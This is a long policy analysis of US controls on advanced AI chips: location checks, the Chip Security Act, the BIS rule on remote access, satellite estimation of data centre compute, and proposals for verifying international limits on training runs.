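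Fleet Intelligence cannot identify who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia that reports from Malaysia every hour passes the location test whether its user is a local bank or a Chinese AI company.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make location checks a legal duty. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led a matching bill in the House. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the annual defence bill in June contains these main provisions:

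| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Chips covered | advanced chips for data centres, when they go to or change hands in a foreign country |
| Timetable after enactment | report to Congress in 210 days, draft rules in 270, final rules within a year |
| Accepted checks | site audits, statements by trusted companies that control the chips, signal delay, or other reliable methods |
| Government powers | verify ownership and location, and keep a register of each chip's location and current user |
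| Later changes | the Commerce Department may require stronger checks after a further review |
| Way out | the department may waive the rules if they unduly burden US competitiveness and other conditions apply |

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its requirements new, untested and "potentially infeasible". That is a reasonable worry about signal checks, since nobody has run them on millions of chips. It is hard to apply to the whole bill, because the bill lets companies send auditors to count chips if they can't make signal checks work. Counting is slow and expensive, but inspectors in many industries do it.

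Foster has disputed the association's claim, citing his own talks with Nvidia. He told *MIT Technology Review* that when he privately asked the company's representatives whether they could comply, they in effect said "yes, of course we can do it", as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports. He said they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

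Foster sponsors the bill and is the only witness, so his account alone should not carry much weight. Better evidence is public. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, points out that Nvidia has described software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop", and that prototypes run on H100 chips. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November then presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify the location and identity of its products. Since Nvidia requires its customers to use such a tool, it can hardly maintain that the idea is infeasible, though it can still argue about cost and reliability.

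Supporters also object that the trade associations want proof that the technology works worldwide before the law requires it, although few companies have a reason to deploy it worldwide without a law. The bill partly addresses the associations' concern, because the Commerce Department must study cost and feasibility first and may set different requirements for different regions.

The bill would apply only when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would largely exclude chips already installed abroad until they are moved. It also would not stop a diverted chip from working.

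#### Its place in the defence bill

As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. Its sponsors attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Support grew in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days after reports of a relationship with an executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed over alleged smuggling of chips to China. The company says it complies with export law.

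On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the act and two companion bills in the final defence package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bills had changed little. Both chambers must still pass the package and the president must sign it. If that happened in December, the final rules on chip location would be due around the end of 2027.

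The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over exports of advanced chips to China. As introduced in the House, it required the Commerce Department to give congressional committees 30 days' notice before approving certain licences, and Congress could block a licence in that time by passing a resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The White House has added provisions to the bill about Chinese access to chips through overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Match Act would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

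### Is a location check a hidden door?

Foreign buyers also object that a seller who can query a chip after the sale may be able to do more than query it. China made this complaint officially on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips for China. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and statements by American experts that tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature.

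Nvidia denied this within days, writing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). It also argued that hackers would eventually also use any secret way into a chip. Critics of location checks often cite the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan for an encryption chip whose spare keys the authorities would hold. The plan failed, partly because foreign customers had no reason to buy such a product.

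Supporters reply that a location check is much more modest. The chip's response to a landmark server contains an identity and a signature, and the delay gives a rough distance. None of this exposes the customer's data. IAPS describes the check as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about their chips, not as surveillance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that chips already send out operating data such as temperature and power draw, so a location check needs little that is new.

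I find the supporters' case convincing for the location check alone. A buyer of Nvidia chips already runs Nvidia's closed firmware and installs its updates. If Nvidia, or a government that could compel it, wanted to disable a chip, it could do so far more directly through an update than through a delay measurement. So the buyer's risk comes mainly from depending on foreign chips at all, and the Chinese government drew that conclusion when it banned some Nvidia chips.

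The worry that location checks will lead to remote shutdown is harder to answer. Huizenga's text states that nothing in it directs the government to require a kill switch, or a geofence that would stop a chip from working outside a set area, but it doesn't prohibit the government from requiring them. Foster told Reuters in 2025 (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*) that he wanted rules to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now plans a bill for 2027 that would make each advanced chip verify its licence before connecting. A Chinese official could quote him in support of the complaint about the H20. An outright ban on remote shutdown in the same law would do more to persuade foreign buyers to accept location checks than another assurance from Nvidia would.

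Some legitimate buyers could not take part in signal checks. The protected network at a site built to the draft SL5 standard has no outside connection, so the chips on it could not respond to a landmark server. The site's owner would have to rely on the audits that the bill also allows.

### The remote access rule

The Chip Security Act deals mainly with where chips are, while a separate rule, in force since 19 November 2026, deals with who uses them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rule to stop companies from getting around the ban on shipments by renting chips in third countries, according to the agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI.) The rule also formally scrapped the Biden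 administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that BIS had never enforced.

Under the new rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides companies from listed countries with more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The listed countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is covered.

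#### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of chip speed in US export rules. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A group of 94 eight-chip servers (752 chips) stays just under the threshold, and a 95th server crosses it. Those 752 chips need about 1 MW of power, as much as a small office block, and would rent for about $16 million a year. Fewer of the newer chips fit under the threshold. A GB200 rack with 72 Blackwell chips comes to about 2.9 million TPP, so four racks stay under it and a fifth crosses it.

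The limit is low compared with what companies use to train leading models. Llama 3 405B was trained on 16,000 H100s and would take about 21 times as long on 752. But the limit allows ordinary business uses, such as a Chinese exporter's foreign office renting a few servers to answer customers' questions.

Before the rule, Nvidia had said it would not sell to customers who rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Under that policy, Chinese companies could have rented up to 50,000 GPUs at a site with 100,000 H100s. The new limit is about 66 times lower, and it does not rise with the size of the site.

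#### Linked sites and indirect customers

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", sites that share resources and workloads over a network as one system. If an operator rents 500 H100s to Chinese companies at each of three sites, each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit. If the sites are linked, they count together at about 24 million and the operator's suppliers need a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

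The rule also covers computing that someone else does "for" a Chinese company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a non-Chinese customer that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for users, is exempt if the company files a report with BIS. This exemption presumably matters to Chinese shopping and video apps with customers abroad.

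The rule requires an exporter to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control any of them. Holland & Knight reads the rule to mean that BIS will presume the exporter knew about the forbidden use if the data centre refuses to provide this information. The article in National Law Review (2026) describes a refusal more mildly, as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. Under either reading, the sale cannot in practice go ahead until the data centre produces its records.

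The duty continues after delivery. If an operator bought chips for a European bank and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the change of use needs a licence.

#### Existing customers and added countries

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face future export restrictions. BIS will judge applications case by case. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

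BIS has also reinterpreted an older rule that restricts exports "for" Chinese companies. It says the rule always covered data centres where a Chinese company was the sole or main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing, and it advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". If BIS is right, some data centres in Southeast Asia were built in breach of a rule their owners believed did not apply, and the 90 days would not necessarily excuse earlier breaches.

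The rule also requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a raised risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the buyer, number, type and destination of the chips each month. A similar licence requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only pre-approved companies.

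### Will it work?

Avellar writes that BIS has a relatively small budget and outdated technology for enforcing the rule, and that even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would not be enough. That sum would buy about 14,000 H100s. BIS therefore depends on exporters for enforcement, and exporters depend on data centres to report honestly about their own paying customers.

Customer checks also have a weakness that location checks do not. Location checks rely on the speed of light, which is constant, while buyers can make their ownership structures as complicated as they like. Avellar considers automated searches of company records a good way to find hidden owners before a sale, but not a way to monitor buyers afterwards. A cloud provider's billing logs contain only the name on the account, and if the customer uses confidential computing, the provider cannot look at the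 work to see whom it might be for.

The rule's legal basis may also be uncertain. US export law was written for goods, so BIS regulates the transfer of the chips instead of their rental. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed and the Senate has not, would give the Commerce Department direct power over remote access. Nvidia has asked Congress to write the November rule into law, but according to a CNBC report it also warned customers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose them to legal action. The company seems to want a law that confirms the present rule without extending it.

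Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US server company with an Asian hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now must meet new compliance requirements. He worried about "vilifying an entire region" but thought the safeguards were worthwhile if they got products into the right hands.

The best argument for the rule is that the old position made little sense. The United States barred Chinese companies from importing a chip into Shanghai but let them rent the same chip in Johor for the same training run. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made this point to TechCrunch before the rule appeared. If the aim is to limit the computing available to Chinese AI developers, where the chips are matters only because it affects how easily they can be inspected.

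Large-scale renting is also easier to detect than smuggling, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one linked system for weeks or months, and somebody has to sign a contract and pay for them. Smaller rentals from many unconnected providers would each stay under the threshold, but chips that cannot exchange results quickly are of little use for a single large training run. Such chips could still answer users' requests, so the rule is likely to restrict training more than inference.

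BIS doesn't have to catch many offenders if the sellers are frightened enough. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, citing CNBC, reports that within days of the announcement, companies that sell Nvidia chips told neoclouds to drop all Chinese customers if they wanted to keep buying. The sellers were also looking for new buyers for GPUs intended for data centres with Chinese tenants. The demand to drop all Chinese customers goes well beyond the rule, which allows neoclouds to serve them up to the threshold. Neoclouds have good reason to comply, since their chips lose value every year and they need the next generation to stay in business.

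That pressure works on companies that want to keep buying American chips openly, but it does nothing about chips already smuggled into China. Chinese developers who lose their rented capacity will have more reason to buy smuggled chips, and DePue's method is one way to check whether they do. If overseas renting largely stops in 2027 and new Chinese models still show traces of Blackwell chips, smuggling will be the more likely source, and Congress will have a stronger reason to insist on location checks.

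## Checks between states: what an outsider can learn about a data centre abroad

Nvidia can make foreign customers report where its chips are because those customers want to buy more. The United States has no such leverage over a data centre in Inner Mongolia full of Huawei chips, and China has none over Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin. A government that wants to know what a rival is building has to observe it from outside or negotiate access.

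A data centre's auditability is the degree to which an outsider can establish what hardware it has, who uses it and for what. An outsider may know only that a large site exists, may also know roughly how much compute it holds, or may even know what the chips are doing. The table lists the evidence for each level.

| Question | Without the host's consent | With limited consent | With full inspection |
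|---|---|---|---|
| Does a large site exist? | satellite images, news, public permits | utility records, a declared list of sites | short-notice visits to suspect buildings |
| How much compute does it hold? | size of the cooling units and substation | import declarations, meter readings | counts of chips and serial numbers |
| What do the chips do? | spies, whistleblowers, traces in published models | customer records, declared training runs | sensors on cables and power lines, repeats of declared work |

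### Finding the site

An AI data centre draws tens of megawatts of power and must remove the same amount as heat, and the equipment for both is usually too big to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish such a site from a factory or warehouse: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays along its edges is probably a warehouse, according to Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The signs vary by country; for example, substations are often indoors in China, as are some in hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates.

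Most of these features are visible in satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel, though counting the smaller fans takes 30 centimetres or better. Commercial images are cheap, at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus covers only 1.3 square kilometres. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images that are too coarse to show fans but frequent enough to show when builders clear the land.

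Finding a data centre is harder than observing one whose location is known. Epoch AI learned from a newspaper that Amazon was building in Mississippi, scanned Madison County for freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled Amazon's site in Indiana. A government hiding a data centre would keep it out of the newspapers and could choose an unfamiliar design.

Small sites are much harder to find than large ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) relies on a test in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every site in the sample above 10 MW, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, but the result has a physical explanation, since large cooling towers are worthwhile only above 5 to 10 MW. A 1 MW site can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel,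 and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Infrared images and electricity records could help where ordinary images fail. Infrared can reveal a warm building that looks ordinary in daylight, but bakeries and steelworks are also warm. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a site starts operating, but a rival state can keep drones out of its airspace. AI sites appear in utility records as large loads that hardly change between day and night. Cryptocurrency mines look much the same, and the United States alone has 137, with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. The utility also belongs to the host country and needs its government's permission to share records with a foreign government.

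Permits are public in much of the United States. Backup diesel generators need an air quality permit, which typically gives their number and capacity and may include blueprints of the whole site. Many other governments, including China's, publish little of this information, so a Chinese analyst can learn more from public records about an American data centre than an American analyst can about a Chinese one.

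### From fans to chips

Epoch AI estimates a site's computing capacity from its cooling equipment. Its researchers collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type and the number and size of its fans. Then they use two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the server and network)

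The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lights, which the cooling units also have to remove.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, was a good test of the method. Satellite images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling from these. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. The two figures differ by less than 1%.

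For a rival state's site, the best worked case is Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, about a campus in Inner Mongolia. The estimate, as updated in November 2026, goes as follows:

1. Four buildings have the dense cooling that AI chips need, with a combined capacity of 286 MW, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a press account of the research.
2. Reports put rack occupancy in the surrounding development zone at about 76%. If Huawei's halls are equally full, the four buildings would use about 217 MW.
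3. Three of the four were operating by August, which gives 170 MW.
4. From Huawei's chip sales and the usual delay before installation, Epoch AI infers about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
5. Together these can perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. An H100 manages about 2 × 10¹⁵, so the site is worth about 81,000 H100s.

The capacities of the substation and backup generators also support the 286 MW figure. The substation can handle 304 MW. The generators can supply only 230 MW, but owners do not always install enough for the full load.

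Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, puts Horinger's power at roughly 120 to 240 MW, or 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are the ones Epoch AI assumes. The estimate uses a regional average occupancy rate, and would rise to about 107,000 H100-equivalents if Huawei had filled its racks.

The type of chip matters more than either error. Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's. If the same buildings held smuggled Nvidia chips, they would have the computing power of about 200,000 H100s, but the fans on the roof would look the same. Epoch AI has good reason to assume that Huawei's own data centre uses Huawei's chips. That assumption would be much weaker at a site with an unknown tenant, where a government enforcing export controls most needs to know which chips are installed.

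Satellite images can also show whether a finished building is operating. Some satellites record colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured fringes in the picture. Cooling towers give off visible vapour in cold weather, and parked cars suggest that staff are present. At Horinger, one building was structurally complete except for several cooling towers in February 2025 but did not start operating until May 2026. An analyst who counted completed buildings would have added its capacity to Huawei's total more than a year too early.

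Epoch AI's cooling model can also be badly wrong. It estimated 1.5 GW for a Fairwater building, far too much for the building's size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be half or twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, the model's results have fallen between 77% and 118% of other estimates for the same sites, but Epoch AI tuned the model on some of those sites. Epoch AI therefore combines sources where possible. At Abilene, six estimates for each building ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

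The IEA used its own satellite tracking to put the capacity of AI sites at 17 GW in September 2026. Its April summary reported that the sites' capacity had more than tripled in 18 months, but gave no method or margin of error for that increase. The agency also uses satellites to compare plans with progress, and found that developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects it tracks.

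Company announcements are a poor substitute for such checks. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with official timelines for Khazna's data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number, type or power use of chips. In the Federation's study, Horinger suggests that they were too pessimistic about power but largely right about type.

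### What the images miss

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute (90% confidence interval 30–79%). Much of the rest is probably in sites below 100 MW, which are too small to attract attention. The method also misses some large sites. For example, Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips.

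National totals therefore have to come from other evidence. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's compute. One is 2.7 million H100-equivalents, based on chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and foreign cloud access. The other is 2.8 million, based on the work that Chinese AI services need to do. The close match may be partly luck, since the second estimate involves much more guessing, as its author admits. Horinger accounts for about 3% of the lower total. It has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

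Sales records can narrow the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips made so far to the companies that own them. The researchers think that further work could trace most of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That million would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site, but it is about ten times the 100,000-chip example.

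Shared sites are a different problem, because even a good estimate of a building's capacity does not show who uses it. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists a Chinese site at 221 MW and 123,000 H100-equivalents, but names ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, only as "possibly" the owner and user of the chips. Outside China, Epoch AI also labels Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site speculative.

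Developers can also spread a training run over many small sites. Ansari notes that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one such run, INTELLECT-1, the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Llama 3 405B has about 40 times as many weights, and nobody has shown that these methods can scale to the largest runs. If they improve, an outsider who knew about every large site could still miss a large training run.

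### What a host government can report

A host government can require operators to disclose information that satellite images cannot show. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced on 12 November 2026 that data centres would have to report their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). They would also have to report their locations, their operators and the large cloud companies they serve. At the time, 55 of the country's 117 approved data centre projects had begun operating.

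The duty is not yet law. The government expects to put a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The duty would cover only GPUs that fall under American export controls, so a data centre that used only Huawei chips would have nothing to declare. That suits Washington's purpose but would be of little use for an agreement that limited AI development by every country.

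On 1 December Johari told Malaysia's Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and said he had asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Yet in November he had said that American authorities could always ask his government for confirmation. Neither government can confirm much alone, but they could learn more by comparing records. For example, if American exporters reported selling 8,000 chips to a Malaysian company that declared only 5,000, investigators would have a specific discrepancy to look into.

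The planned power figures are a weak check on the number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that chips differ in power and rarely run at their rated maximum. Suppose a site declares 1,000 H100 servers and its computers draw 7.3 MW. That could be 1,000 servers at their usual average load or 860 at full load. The 140 missing servers would hold about 1,100 chips, more than the November rule lets a data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence. The minister did not say whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers or accept inspections, either of which would make the check much stronger.

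Some operators cannot say who uses their buildings. A colocation company rents out space, power and cooling, and may know little about what its tenants do or who their customers are. Royce Tan of MBSB Research told The Straits Times that many operators have also signed confidentiality agreements. He thinks the first priority is a confidential reporting system that would identify the affected sites without exposing commercial secrets.

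A host's willingness to investigate also matters. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on 12 November Johari said there were no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, the local unit of Megaspeed, and that he could see no law that would apply if it had bought the GPUs for its own data centres. Six days later, CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reported that Malaysia was investigating the unit. Johari added that his government had received no evidence of illegal re-exports by data centre tenants and needed shipping documents before it could accuse anybody. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, so it has reason both to satisfy Washington and to avoid frightening its tenants.

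### Proposals for checking a treaty

An agreement to limit AI development would need more than voluntary reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, divides verification into four questions: whether the declared work happened as claimed, whether the declared models and data meet the rules, whether the known sites did anything else, and whether anybody has a hidden site. The paper covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which excludes universities and most businesses.

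They propose six layers of checks, each largely independent of the others, so that cheating has to defeat all of them.

| Layer | How it would work | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | confidential computing is on sale; checking a whole workload with it is research |
| Network taps | devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
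| Power meters and other sensors | sensors estimate how much work a site did, and secure chips repeat samples of it | meters exist; reliable analysis is research |
| Whistleblower programmes | staff report violations privately | ready to use, uncertain effect |
| Staff interviews | inspectors look for inconsistent stories | ready to use, depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | spies, intercepted messages and hacking | in use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

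Satellite images are only a supplement in this scheme. States will probably be able to evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that depend on people could start almost immediately, but they work best where staff can speak freely. An outsider therefore learns less from them the more tightly a state controls the staff of its AI sites.

Ansari sorts 20 hardware-related mechanisms by readiness. Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, export controls and physical inspections are available today. Chip registries and software location checks need engineering but no new science. On-chip operation counters, proofs of what a training run did, and remote off-switches still need research. The least developed idea would require several governments to approve each large training run cryptographically before it could start.

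The most useful mechanisms for a treaty are mostly the least ready, with physical inspection the main exception. H100s already contain counters that record their operations, for example, but the chip's firmware can access them, and engineers designed them to find bugs, not to catch a government cheating. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, which would need another four years to spread widely. If work began now, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. By then, advanced chipmaking may no longer be concentrated in a few companies that governments can regulate, a change Ansari expects between about 2032 and 2036. The readiness ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so classified projects could be further along.

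Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements and ask how each could fail. Monitored chips might be used for forbidden work, new chips might go unmonitored, or old chips might be kept at hidden sites. Most of the proposed measures address the first problem. The researchers think it is solvable, because inspectors could always shut down a monitored site if its use was in doubt. They expect to be able to track new chips as well, since three companies make all high-bandwidth memory and one, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced processors. They think a treaty will fail first because of hidden sites.

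Ansari identifies immature chip technology as the bottleneck, while Koopmanschap and Barten identify detection. They differ partly because Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as an acceptable last resort and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. This is a large omission because neither rival would readily shut down a military data centre over the other's doubts. They would need a reliable way to resolve those doubts while the chips kept running, so Ansari's problem comes first for sites that both governments know about.

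### Proving compliance without showing the work

An inspector who could read everything on a data centre's chips could check compliance with any rule, but could also steal model weights, training methods and, at some sites, military plans. Designers of treaty checks therefore look for ways to confirm a few facts without revealing anything else.

The leading idea for training runs uses hashes, the short fingerprints that also underlie attestation. Ansari describes a version by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, which works roughly like this:

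1. While training a model, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights and a list of the data used since the last copy. It gives the inspectors only the hashes.
2. The inspectors choose a few of the intervals between copies at random.
3. The developer loads the copies and data for those intervals onto a small cluster that both sides have examined and guard together.
4. The cluster repeats the training for each interval and reports only whether the results match.

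Inspectors who check a random sample of the record can catch a developer who falsified even a small part of it. If 5% of the intervals are false and the inspectors check 60, the chance that they miss all the false ones is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

The amount of repeated work depends on how often the developer saves a copy of the model. If a run of 10²⁷ operations is divided into 1,000 intervals between copies, repeating 60 of them would take 1,000 H100s nearly five years, assuming the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers. With 100,000 intervals, repeating 60 would take about 17 days. The copies would then fill at least 80 petabytes for a model the size of Llama 3 405B, which is not much storage for a company that can afford such a run.

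Other problems are harder to solve with money. Chips can produce slightly different results for the same calculation, so an honest developer could fail an exact comparison, while a looser comparison leaves room for fraud. Someone could also design code or data to pass the repeat test while hiding forbidden work, and Baker and colleagues list ways to detect this as an open research problem. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would prove compliance mathematically without revealing the inputs, are still too slow for training runs of this size.

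Both states have to trust the shared cluster, but the United States and China would each suspect chips made by the other. Ansari considers sabotage during design or manufacture a more serious threat than attacks on finished chips, because one hidden flaw would spread to a whole production run. Attestation also requires rivals to trust the manufacturer, because it depends on the manufacturer's keys. Checks outside the chip therefore look more promising. The two sides could design a power meter or network tap together and take random samples apart. These devices would also work with older chips.

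### A cap on training runs

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train a model with more than a certain number of operations. The agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare propose limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷, and the European Union presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵. How long a hidden site would take to exceed the limit follows from its size:

time = cap ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of peak speed achieved)

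The table uses H100s at 40% of their peak speed, as before. Training on 8-bit numbers would roughly halve the times.

| Hidden site | Cap of 10²⁵ | Cap of 10²⁶ | Cap of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |

Satellites can usually find a site of 10,000 H100s if nobody tries to hide it. With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a site just below that size hardly matters, because breaking the cap would take close to 100,000 chips and about 130 MW. With a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, a site too small to find reliably could be used to break the agreement in about a month. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could conceivably conceal even 100,000 chips, though with difficulty.

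The cap would also have to fall over time. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁶ in a little over two years. More efficient chips add to the problem because they let a 10 MW site hold more computing power. As a result, an agreement that the two states could check in 2027 might be impossible to check by 2030.

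At known sites, inspectors would compare the work that the chips could have done with the work that the operator declared. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would use about 700 million of them, or 80%, which would be very hard to pass off as something else. A run of 10²⁶ would use 8%, which could fall within the ordinary uncertainty about how busy the chips were. Power meters alone would not be enough, because an operator could declare forbidden training as inference. Programs that classify workloads have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody was trying to fool them in those tests.

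A developer could also split one large run into several smaller ones, each under the cap. The hashes would help inspectors catch this. Every declared run would have to start from random weights or from weights whose hash matches an earlier declaration, and inspectors would add up the operations along each chain of runs. Distillation is harder to catch, because a smaller model can learn from a larger one's outputs without inheriting its weights. But the larger model has to be trained first, so inspectors would still have a chance to find that run.

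Military sites are the hardest part, because forbidden training will move there if the agreement exempts them, and foreign inspectors will visit places that do secret work if it doesn't. As a compromise, each state could keep a few exempt sites of limited size. With a cap of 10²⁷ operations, an exempt site of 10,000 H100s would need eight years to exceed it, and the other side could roughly check the site's size from its cooling equipment and substation. The compromise would fail with a cap of 10²⁵, or if several exempt sites could train one model together. Both states would therefore have reason to choose a high cap, even if a lower one would do more for safety.

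### Would any government agree?

No government appears to have opened its AI data centres to treaty inspectors from a rival state. Malaysia's planned disclosures and its offer to answer American questions are much more limited, and the site audits in the proposed Chip Security Act would be a condition of buying American chips. Ansari has to draw lessons about inspection from nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and money laundering.

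The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, combines accounts of declared material with inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Chip registries, power meters and site visits could serve similar purposes for AI. The IAEA's seals and cameras only have to reveal interference, and Ansari sets the same standard for AI hardware. Other countries can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same approach for AI.

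The comparison with nuclear safeguards has limits. Nuclear material gives off radiation that instruments can detect at a border, and AI chips do not. A country can also copy model weights, unlike uranium. The IAEA's system took decades to build and still has gaps, while the leading AI sites double their power capacity every ten months.

The argument that governments will never accept such checks has four steps:

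1. The largest AI sites hold a country's most valuable commercial secrets and, increasingly, military ones.
2. Any check strong enough to catch a determined state would expose some of those secrets.
3. A rival would exploit whatever it learned.
4. So each state would rather have no agreement than let the inspectors in.

The argument depends on its second step. Shared clusters and jointly built sensors are meant to make that step false, but nobody has shown that they do. Even detailed power measurements might reveal what kind of model a site is training. Inspection and security conflict more at a site built to the draft SL5 standard. Inspectors could still count cooling units and read a power meter outside the barrier, but a network tap would have to go inside, on a network that is meant to be isolated.

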